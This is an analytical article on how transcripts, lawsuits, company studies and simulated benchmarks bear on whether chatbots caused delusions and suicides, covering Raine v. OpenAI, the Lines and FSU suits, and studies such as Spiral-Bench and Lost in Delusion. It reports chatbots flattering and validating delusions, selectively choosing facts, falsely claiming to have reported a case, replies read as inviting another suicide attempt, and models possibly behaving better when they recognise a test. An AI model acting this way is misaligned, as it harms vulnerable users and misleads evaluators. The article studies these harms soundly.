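She starts at even odds. Each reply that favours the false belief multiplies her odds on it by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. The researchers count her as catastrophically misled once she is 99% sure of the false belief, or at odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² about 130, this takes 12 more replies in favour of the false belief than against it.

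An impartial chatbot sends a misleading reply 40% of the time, so the chance that misleading replies ever outnumber accurate ones by 12 is (0.4/0.6)¹², or 0.8%. A chatbot that is always sycophantic repeats the user's own opinion back to her as if it were new evidence, so the first few opinions she happens to voice have a large effect on what she ends up believing. In half of the simulated conversations with this chatbot, she became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

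Making the chatbot stick to true facts helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it always picks whichever of its two true facts better supports what she says. When she voices the false belief, it sends a misleading fact unless both facts point to the truth, so she gets one 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time. When she voices the true belief, it sends a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which happens 0.4², or 16%, of the time. If she is undecided, these average 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, the next fact is more likely to strengthen it than to weaken it.

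Warning the user also helps only partly. The researchers simulated a user who understood the way sycophantic chatbots choose their replies and tried to work out how sycophantic hers was. She was misled much less often. But when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that only selected true facts misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to notice.

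This answers one argument a defendant might make, that only someone already ill could believe such things. But it doesn't show that sycophancy misled Brooks. Chandra and colleagues could set the rate of sycophancy to zero and run the conversation 10,000 more times, but Brooks's conversation in May 2025 happened only once, so there is no version without sycophancy to compare it with. Their simulated user also has no source of information except the chatbot, whereas Brooks had friends and a job, and was emailing experts, though they weren't replying.

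His log doesn't fit the simulated mechanism very well, either. A chatbot that always supports the opinion just voiced would have agreed with Brooks when he doubted the theory. ChatGPT instead defended the theory against his doubts more than 50 times. This could still be sycophancy if he was hoping for reassurance, but it could equally be a chatbot staying consistent with its own earlier replies, a tendency the simulation leaves out. Before applying the argument to a real case, an analyst should check that the chatbot's replies shifted with the user's opinions.

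### What a court has to decide

Civil courts have to decide whether something caused a harm without knowing what would have happened otherwise. In the United States, a plaintiff normally has to prove that each part of a claim is more likely true than not.

Something is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In California, judges usually ask juries whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Conduct generally fails that test if the same harm would have occurred without it. A harm can have several but-for causes, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the chatbot was the only one. A defendant also can't escape liability just because the victim was unusually vulnerable.

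Statistics could help with but-for cause if anyone had them. Let *p₁* be the chance of harm for users who have such conversations, and *p₀* the chance for the same users if they had talked to a safer product. Of the users who came to harm, the share who would otherwise have been safe is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the conversations raise the risk of suicide from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, they caused at least two-thirds of the suicides among users, and a court that knew nothing else about a user could find causation more likely than not. If they raise it only to 1.5 in 1,000, the minimum is one-third. The formula gives a minimum because a chatbot may also prevent some suicides. If it prevented as many as it caused, the risk would be the same with or without it, and the formula would give zero even though the chatbot had caused some deaths. Nobody has good estimates of either risk for chatbots,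 so lawyers have to argue from the individual's history.

Proximate cause, or legal cause, limits how far liability reaches. Every death has countless but-for causes (events without which it would not have happened), so courts ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct and whether a later act broke the chain of causation. For this reason, they have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide or crime, though there are exceptions.

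Claims of design defect and failure to warn concern the product. In California, a plaintiff can show that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. A failure-to-warn claim requires that the maker knew or could have known of a danger that ordinary users wouldn't recognise, and gave no adequate warning of it. For either claim, the plaintiff must also show that the defect or missing warning caused the harm. A missing warning didn't cause the harm if the user would have ignored any warning.

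These rules apply to products, and OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, The San Francisco Focal reports. If the courts agree, the plaintiffs could lose their strict liability claims, which don't require them to prove that the company was careless. They could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove carelessness as well as causation.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents filed their suit in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they allege defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. In the complaint, they describe the death as "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" (quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). That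 wording is meant to help establish proximate cause, since a company is more likely to be liable for a result it could have predicted.

In the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but this sixfold difference may reflect how much more chatbots write than their users. ChatGPT wrote about 11 words for each of Brooks's. If that ratio of words was the same in Adam's chats, ChatGPT mentioned suicide only about half as often per word as he did. The count also doesn't separate encouragement from prevention. A message that gives the number of a suicide hotline mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions may include some of the 100-odd referrals to help that OpenAI cites. To separate the two, someone would have to label each message by its purpose.

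The referrals help OpenAI because they are evidence that ChatGPT didn't simply encourage him. But they also suggest that it detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation, which supports the family's case that the harm was foreseeable. The family also says OpenAI had an alternative. According to Bloomberg Law, the family notes in its complaint that the company uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material, and alleges that it chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

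This makes the but-for question more precise. The family has to show only that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had ended those conversations, not that he would have lived in a world without chatbots. Engineers could test whether such a block would have worked on the recorded messages, but they can't test what he would have done next. He might have talked to his parents, found another chatbot, or told nobody.

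OpenAI's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant here too. If he had been at risk for years, the conversations didn't create that risk. His history makes it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but it doesn't show that he would have, since he had lived through those years and most people who think about suicide don't die by it. It also makes it more plausible that he was vulnerable enough for a bad reply to lead to his death. Medical records, and people who knew him before and after he began to confide in ChatGPT, would be better evidence of a change in him than the log.

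No ruling on any of this had been reported by early December 2026, and the counts and quotations on both sides still come from the parties themselves. The court may never decide whether the conversation caused the harm. Legal experts told Daily Journal that the case could depend on whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what ChatGPT writes.

### The rule of completeness

OpenAI objected in November 2025 that the Raine complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. A complaint can quote selectively because it states allegations and isn't evidence. At trial, under the rule of completeness, if one side shows the jury part of a record, the other side can introduce whatever else is needed to understand it fairly.

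The details vary between courts. Section 356 of California's Evidence Code lets the opposing party go into the whole conversation or document on the same subject, along with any other writing needed to understand the quoted part. In federal courts, Rule 106 lets the opposing party insist that the jury hear the missing part with the quotation, rather than days later, after it has formed an impression.

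Suppose a family's lawyer reads out a reply in which a chatbot told a user not to confide in his mother. The company could use the rule to bring in the user's message that the chatbot was answering, and a reply ten minutes later that urged him to call a crisis line. It probably couldn't bring in six months of homework questions. An exchange about his mother from a month earlier would be open to argument. The rule can't restore a deleted chat. Families can use it too, if the company reads out a referral to a crisis line and leaves out the reply that undermined it.

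A fairer selection makes it easier to judge how the model behaved. It helps less in judging whether the conversation caused the harm, because even a full transcript records only what the user and the model wrote.

### The Lines and Florida State University suits

Michael Lines survived a suicide attempt and sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 July 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents him, says he is bringing seven claims, including product liability and negligence. It alleges that he had told ChatGPT about his bipolar diagnosis, and that GPT-4o still affirmed his suspicion that he was a messianic figure. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) opens with a ChatGPT message from the day of the attempt, telling him that this was his "moment to step out".

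The diagnosis could help either side. Bipolar disorder can produce religious delusions without a chatbot, so OpenAI could argue that he would have become ill anyway. But if he had told ChatGPT about the diagnosis, his lawyers can argue that OpenAI could more easily have foreseen the harm. He had told ChatGPT that he feared he was being delusional, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). Since he already had doubts, a reply that supported them might have made a difference.

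One exchange shows why the surrounding messages matter. A few days after the attempt, Lines wrote that his "attempt to go offline failed miserably". ChatGPT replied by offering a "full systems sweep" and asking whether he wanted to "go dark for real this time", Ars Technica reports. Read alone, the exchange could seem to be about a computer. Whether the reply was a misunderstanding or an invitation to try again depends on how he and ChatGPT had used such words before. Either way, it can't have caused the first attempt, but it is evidence of how the product behaved towards someone at high risk.

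Unlike Adam Raine, Lines can testify about what he believed and why he acted. His testimony is valuable because the logs don't show which replies he took seriously. But he didn't feel ready to read the logs until six months later, and his memory of that time may be mixed up with what he read. He also has an interest in the outcome, as does Brooks, whose own suit against OpenAI is on the Superior Court of California's list of coordinated cases.

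The attacker in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University used ChatGPT. A woman is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the case. It argued that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and no legal obligation to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

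Her case on causation is harder in one respect, because the harm came through someone else's deliberate crime. The log may show what the shooter told ChatGPT, but what OpenAI knew also depends on whether its systems flagged the account and whether anyone looked at it. The judge won't weigh such evidence yet, because a court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. The ruling on OpenAI's motion therefore won't establish whether ChatGPT was harmless or encouraged anyone.

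No ruling on that motion and no finding on causation in the Lines suit had been reported by early December 2026. The San Francisco Focal reported on 1 December that the coordinated proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had grown from twelve cases in February to 33. KQED reported the same day that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

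## What transcripts show that controlled evaluations do not, and the reverse

A transcript contains only the replies that one product gave to one person. Parents who argue that a safer design would have saved their son need other evidence of what that design would have done, and a company that says harmful replies are rare needs evidence about its other users. The table compares how well transcripts, controlled evaluations, and AI companies' studies of their own users' conversations support the five claims that people make from transcripts.

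| Claim | Transcripts | Controlled evaluations | Companies' studies of their users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did this at least once | Strong, if the record is genuine | Show only that it happens in a test | Could show it, but outsiders can't look |
| It does this repeatedly in such contexts | A rate for the people whose logs we have | A rate for the test conversations | The best source for all users, if the classifier is accurate |
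| Another or newer model would do the same | No evidence without a replay | Strong, for the situations tested | Possible for the company's own models |
| A particular feature explains it | Suggest which features to test | Strong, if only that feature changes | Before-and-after comparisons, which other changes can confuse |
| The conversation caused the harm | Show what the person read and when | Very little | Very little without medical records |

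Transcripts are the strongest evidence that a failure can happen in a product people use. A single authentic message disproves the claim that ChatGPT never does something. Transcripts also come from the full product, with its system prompt, memory and filters in place, while most evaluations use developer interfaces, where results can differ a lot from those in the app.

Evaluations provide better evidence than transcripts for claims about other models and particular features, because the researcher can change one thing and keep the rest the same. They provide little evidence about whether a conversation caused harm, since nobody in a simulated conversation can be harmed.

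### Why harmful logs can't give a rate

People usually hand over a log because something went wrong. This is selection on the outcome, so the logs do not show how often the same behaviour occurs without harm.

Suppose that in 80% of the conversations that end in harm, the chatbot has called the user's idea groundbreaking. That sounds damning. But if it does so in 80% of harmless conversations too, the compliment doesn't help us tell the two apart. The general rule is

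odds of harm given the behaviour = overall odds of harm × (share of harmful logs with it / share of harmless logs with it)

If the compliment appears in 80% of both harmful and harmless conversations, seeing it doesn't change the odds of harm. If it appears in 80% of harmful conversations but only 20% of harmless ones, seeing it multiplies the odds by 4. If one conversation in 10,000 ends in harm, the risk in the second case is about 1 in 2,500 with the compliment and 1 in 40,000 without it. An analyst couldn't learn which case is real from another thousand harmful logs, but might from a hundred harmless ones.

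A behaviour can also be very common in both groups and still matter. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other diseases. Of the men with cancer, 99.7% smoked, but so did 95.8% of the others. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, which gives an odds ratio of 14. If Doll and Hill had studied only the cancer patients, they would have found that nearly all of them smoked, which was also true of men in general at the time.

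The harmless conversations also need to be about as long as the harmful ones. If each reply has a 2% chance of showing some behaviour, it will appear at least once in 13% of conversations with seven replies and in 98% of those with 200. Harmful conversations are often very long, so almost any behaviour would be more likely to appear in them, even if it had nothing to do with the harm.

### What the companies can see

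The ideal comparison would apply the 28 Stanford codes to ordinary chats. The closest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), uses different codes. It classified 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations that were very unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. On the scale for "reality distortion potential", 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, were rated "severe", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

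In the Stanford logs, by contrast, an LLM judge found the chatbots endorsing a delusion in 29.4% of their messages. We can't calculate a ratio between the two figures, because this one counts messages and the other counts conversations, and the models and definitions also differ. But the gap is so large that chatbots very probably endorse delusions much less often in ordinary chats than in these logs. They may give praise nearly as often, though, to people who want help with a cover letter.

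The Claude study also found patterns like those in the published cases. When Claude distorted reality, it usually validated what the user already believed and seldom invented something. Most of these conversations escalated, and few users checked the claims against outside evidence. In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them that ordinary events confirmed it. These findings come from Claude's summaries of groups of similar conversations, which let the researchers study patterns without reading private chats. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

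Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential more often than to conversations in general. A company that relied on complaints to find such conversations would therefore miss many of them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed 800 million weekly users, according to Santa Clara University, which would put the two groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

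Nicholls and colleagues describe OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% from Sharma and colleagues' Claude study as comparable, while warning that the definitions are broad and the methods differ. The similarity is probably a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, so a manic user who got excellent advice from ChatGPT would still count. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude behaved badly, whatever state the user was in.

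Neither figure measures the share of users whom a chatbot has made ill. Some of ChatGPT's users would show signs of psychosis or mania even if the chatbot never affected anyone's mental health.

Estimates of rates this low are also very sensitive to false positives. Suppose that 0.03% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the classifier detects 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.046% of everyone else, the estimate will be 0.07%, and two-thirds of the people it flags will be false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, the estimate will rise to about 0.12%, even though the users are the same. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. It also says that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

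The published checks on the Claude study's classifier are not very demanding. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but there are only four levels. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate", so it would also score over 95% on any test set with fewer than 5% severe cases. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their results shouldn't be read as precise estimates.

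OpenAI's figure is for one week, so the share of regular users affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week. OpenAI doesn't say which is closer to the truth.

The overall rate of potentially harmful conversations also depends on the mix of subjects. About 8% of the Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems the researchers measured, compared with under 1% of those on software. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if no one were any safer.

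Independent evaluators can't see the conversations behind any of these rates, so they must take the company reports "at face value", as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* puts it. But Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, so other researchers could apply them to the Stanford logs or to a public collection such as WildChat. Running the same classifier on harmful and ordinary logs would provide the comparison that both kinds of study lack.

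Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and announces tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it doesn't update the 0.07% figure. Among more than 500,000 user-rated conversations in the Claude study, moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers can't say whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different users started giving ratings.

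The best figure from outside the companies comes from the Vanderbilt hospital study by Bergson and colleagues. They found 28 cases among the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026), or about one patient in 7,700. For 61% of the 28, it was their first episode of psychosis (Dolan, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, 2026). The true rate is probably higher, since a case could be counted only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot and written it down. The rate is also for psychiatric patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot.

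### Simulated conversations

Researchers can create the conversations themselves instead of waiting for harm to occur. In August 2025 Sam Paech, an independent researcher, released Spiral-Bench. In each of its 30 conversations, Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" who talks to the tested model for 20 turns. The subjects include conspiracies, AI consciousness and the user's own theories. GPT-5 grades every reply on nine behaviours, such as pushback, escalation and claims of consciousness. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points at launch, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

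GPT-5 was therefore grading its own replies when it got one of the top scores. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which reused 14 of the opening messages, offers some reassurance about GPT-5 as a judge. Each of that study's two human graders agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human, and the main results were the same whoever did the grading.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed script instead of a simulated user. A clinician wrote 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, in which a lonely or curious user gradually develops a delusion and then wants to act on it. They cover eight stories, each with an explicit version, where the user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly, and an implicit version, where he disguises them as ordinary requests. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (agreeing with it or adding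 to it).

The eight models averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest, at 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42, while GPT-4o scored 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user get help. The models did significantly worse in the implicit versions, and models that confirmed delusions also tended to help with harmful plans.

The script gives every model the same messages, but the user can't react to the replies. Au Yeung and colleagues also ran each scenario only once per model, although repeating it would have been easy.

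The choice of simulated user can greatly change a model's results. Claude Sonnet 4 scored best in the scripted test and quite well in *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025), which used characters Hua wrote, but it did poorly on Spiral-Bench. Hua concludes that Claude was susceptible to the particular kind of character Spiral-Bench uses. Real users could resemble any of these characters, so a ranking from one benchmark doesn't establish which models are safer in general.

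*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) is the best-controlled of these simulations. It drew on 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional users. A language model played each user in two versions, one distressed and delusional, the other only distressed. Both versions began with the same harmless messages, became more distressed on the same schedule over 16 turns, and ended by talking about harming themselves or others. This design separates the effect of the delusion from the effect of the distress. The study generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

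When the user was delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models in 53% to 61%. The delusion also made some models less likely to suggest help. In the last four turns, OLMo 3 7B suggested help at least once in 66% of conversations with users who were distressed but not delusional, compared with 22% of those with delusional users. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, however, suggested help more often to delusional users.

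Aquilina and colleagues then asked the models to rate the user's distress before replying. In the last four turns, each model rated it as moderate at least 88% of the time, even with delusional users. So the weaker models could recognise the distress when asked, but often didn't act on it.

The researchers could also test remedies, which nobody can do with a transcript alone. Having the four weaker models assess the user's distress before each reply made them less likely to assist with harm, but the benefit disappeared when the user was delusional. Confirmation of delusions fell significantly only when the model assessed whether the user was delusional and wrote itself advice on how to respond. This approach still depends on the model recognising a delusion. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns where the user was only distressed.

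This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of each remedy, because the simulated user's messages changed along with the replies. Aquilina and colleagues say a stronger design would test every remedy on the same fixed conversation history.

These conversations have at most 20 turns, while one in the Stanford logs has 5,067 messages. Nicholls and colleagues add that we don't know whether a language model can convincingly simulate someone in crisis, and cite research in which LLM judges missed failures that human experts noticed. Models may also classify synthetic tests as tests, as GPT-5.2 usually did in OpenAI's check. If a model behaves better when it does so, its score will overstate how well it behaves with real users.

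One comparison suggests that simulations may be too easy. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of simulated turns but endorsed them in 11.9% of its replies to real users' messages in *DelusionEval*. However, "confirmed" and "endorsed" are defined differently, and Moore and colleagues chose difficult excerpts in which another model had already behaved badly.

### What became of the 2025 findings

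Critics of transcript studies say they are anecdotes about models companies have since replaced. Most of the Stanford logs do come from GPT-4o, and newer OpenAI models have done much better. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. A log from May 2025 therefore can't show whether today's ChatGPT would treat Allan Brooks the same way.

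But evaluations go out of date too. GPT-5's behaviour through the developer interface had largely reversed within two months, although its label stayed the same. Companies have also released newer models than those tested above. Old models can stay in use, though, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 8B can keep using it.

Defenders of transcript evidence reply that transcripts revealed failures that short tests had missed, and the companies' own results support this. Three Claude models scored almost the same on Anthropic's single-message tests about suicide and self-harm, but Opus 4.1 responded appropriately only 36% of the time when it had to continue real conversations. OpenAI announced only in October 2025, after that summer's reports of delusions, that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard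 tests for new models. On OpenAI's new set of difficult mental health conversations, the previous version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 27% of the time and the updated version 92%. OpenAI had picked these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so ordinary users would have seen a rate far above 27%. Still, the company had released a model before it had a test that could reveal this weakness.

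Transcripts can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to look for. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported his case to OpenAI, and none of Spiral-Bench's nine behaviours is specifically about a chatbot lying about what it can do.

The simulations depend on real cases. Aquilina and colleagues drew on news reports, court documents and people's own accounts, and Nicholls and colleagues used published case reports. This makes the scenarios more realistic, but the tests can miss problems that researchers don't take from the cases. Aquilina and colleagues tested delusions about sentient AI, emotional dependence and spiritual missions, but not persecution. Yet Stein-Erik Soelberg believed that his mother was monitoring him, and the Claude study found a whole group of conversations about persecution.

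Later work has confirmed some of the conclusions that people drew from the 2025 cases and narrowed others.

| What the 2025 cases suggested | What later work found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o readily supports false beliefs | It did worse than GPT-5 in the app and worse than GPT-5.4 on real logs | Confirmed |
| Other companies' models would behave much as ChatGPT did | Some confirm delusions in over half of turns, others in fewer than 5% | True of some models |
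| Safeguards weaken as conversations get longer | Some models got worse, but others became more cautious | False as a general rule |
| Sycophancy explains the spirals | Accepting the user's premises and staying consistent with earlier replies also matter | Narrowed |
| Memory across chats makes delusions worse | The main tests ran without memory | Still untested |

The evidence on conversation length comes closest to overturning a 2025 finding. In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, the models that became more cautious often used their existing relationship with the user to make a change of course easier to accept, for example by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that, in the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and then less and less, while GPT-5 did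 so more as the conversation went on, which is what a user with a worsening delusion needs.

The evidence against sycophancy as the main explanation is weaker. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' consistency with their own earlier replies mattered more than sycophancy, but they inferred this from a statistical model and didn't vary the consistency experimentally. Aquilina and colleagues found that long runs of replies accepting the user's premises correlated with fewer offers of help when the user was delusional (−0.44), but with slightly more when the user was only distressed (0.26). Comforting the user correlated with fewer offers of help in both groups. These are also only correlations, although the matched users make them more informative. Accepting someone's premises is also arguably a kind of sycophancy, so the finding may be better evidence about which kind of sycophancy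 matters than about whether sycophancy matters.

Memory is the most important gap in the controlled evaluations. *DelusionEval* had no memory system, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. The latter paper describes memory as a suspected contributor to delusions but could not test it. It wouldn't be hard for OpenAI to test whether memory has this effect.

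An evaluation cannot disprove an account of what a chatbot wrote in a particular case, because generating new replies doesn't change what it wrote then.

### Case reports in medicine

Doctors have long disagreed about how much a few striking cases can prove. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (2001), by the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, argues that case reports are very good at detecting something new. The standard example is thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea and that caused severe malformations in their babies. In a letter of a few sentences to *The Lancet* in December 1961, the obstetrician William McBride wrote that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe malformations, and that about 1.5% of babies normally have abnormalities.

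The best-known failure appeared in the same journal in 1998, when Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with developmental disorders. For most of them, a parent or doctor had linked the symptoms to the MMR vaccine. Studies of hundreds of thousands of children later found no link between the vaccine and autism, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Even if the 12 reports had been accurate, they would have been weak evidence. Most children got the vaccine, and parents often first notice autism at about the age when children receive it, so the symptoms would often appear after vaccination by coincidence.

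McBride had a comparison rate, and the malformations he saw were otherwise very rare. Chatbot cases are more like the vaccine cases, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and psychosis often begins in young adulthood anyway. Some people will therefore become psychotic soon after they start using one, even if it has no effect on them, so the number of such people is weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

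But unlike a vaccination record, a transcript shows what the chatbot told the patient, and sometimes that he repeated it or acted on it the same day. This makes some explanations much more plausible than the timing alone would. For example, the London patient refused olanzapine after GPT-4o had advised him against it.

### Accident investigation

Air accident investigators also work with cases selected because something went wrong. They look for a mechanism, then test whether it could have produced what they found. They don't use the wreckage to estimate how often aircraft crash.

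In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight over the Mediterranean. British investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate thousands of flights. The fuselage split from metal fatigue, and wreckage from the seabed showed the same kind of failure. Two accidents and one good experiment were enough to justify redesigning the aircraft, but not to estimate the accident rate reliably.

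An analyst can use a transcript in much the same way, by finding a possible mechanism in it and then testing that mechanism on the model. The test is less conclusive for a chatbot because a simulated user may not respond as a person would, whereas metal in a tank fails much as it does in the air. Testing is more useful for explaining why the model gave a bad reply than how the reply affected the user.

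Aviation also keeps accident investigation separate from blame. Under Annex 13 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, parties to a damages suit cannot use the investigating board's reports as evidence. With chatbots, much of the record becomes public through lawsuits, in which each side has a reason to select the parts that help it and the company has a reason to keep the rest sealed.

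Aviation investigators also use reports of incidents that could have ended badly, such as two aircraft passing too close to each other. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report them. The borderline conversations that the Stanford researchers want companies to share would similarly show what a chatbot wrote to people who seemed at risk but came to no harm, a comparison that a collection of harmful logs can't provide.
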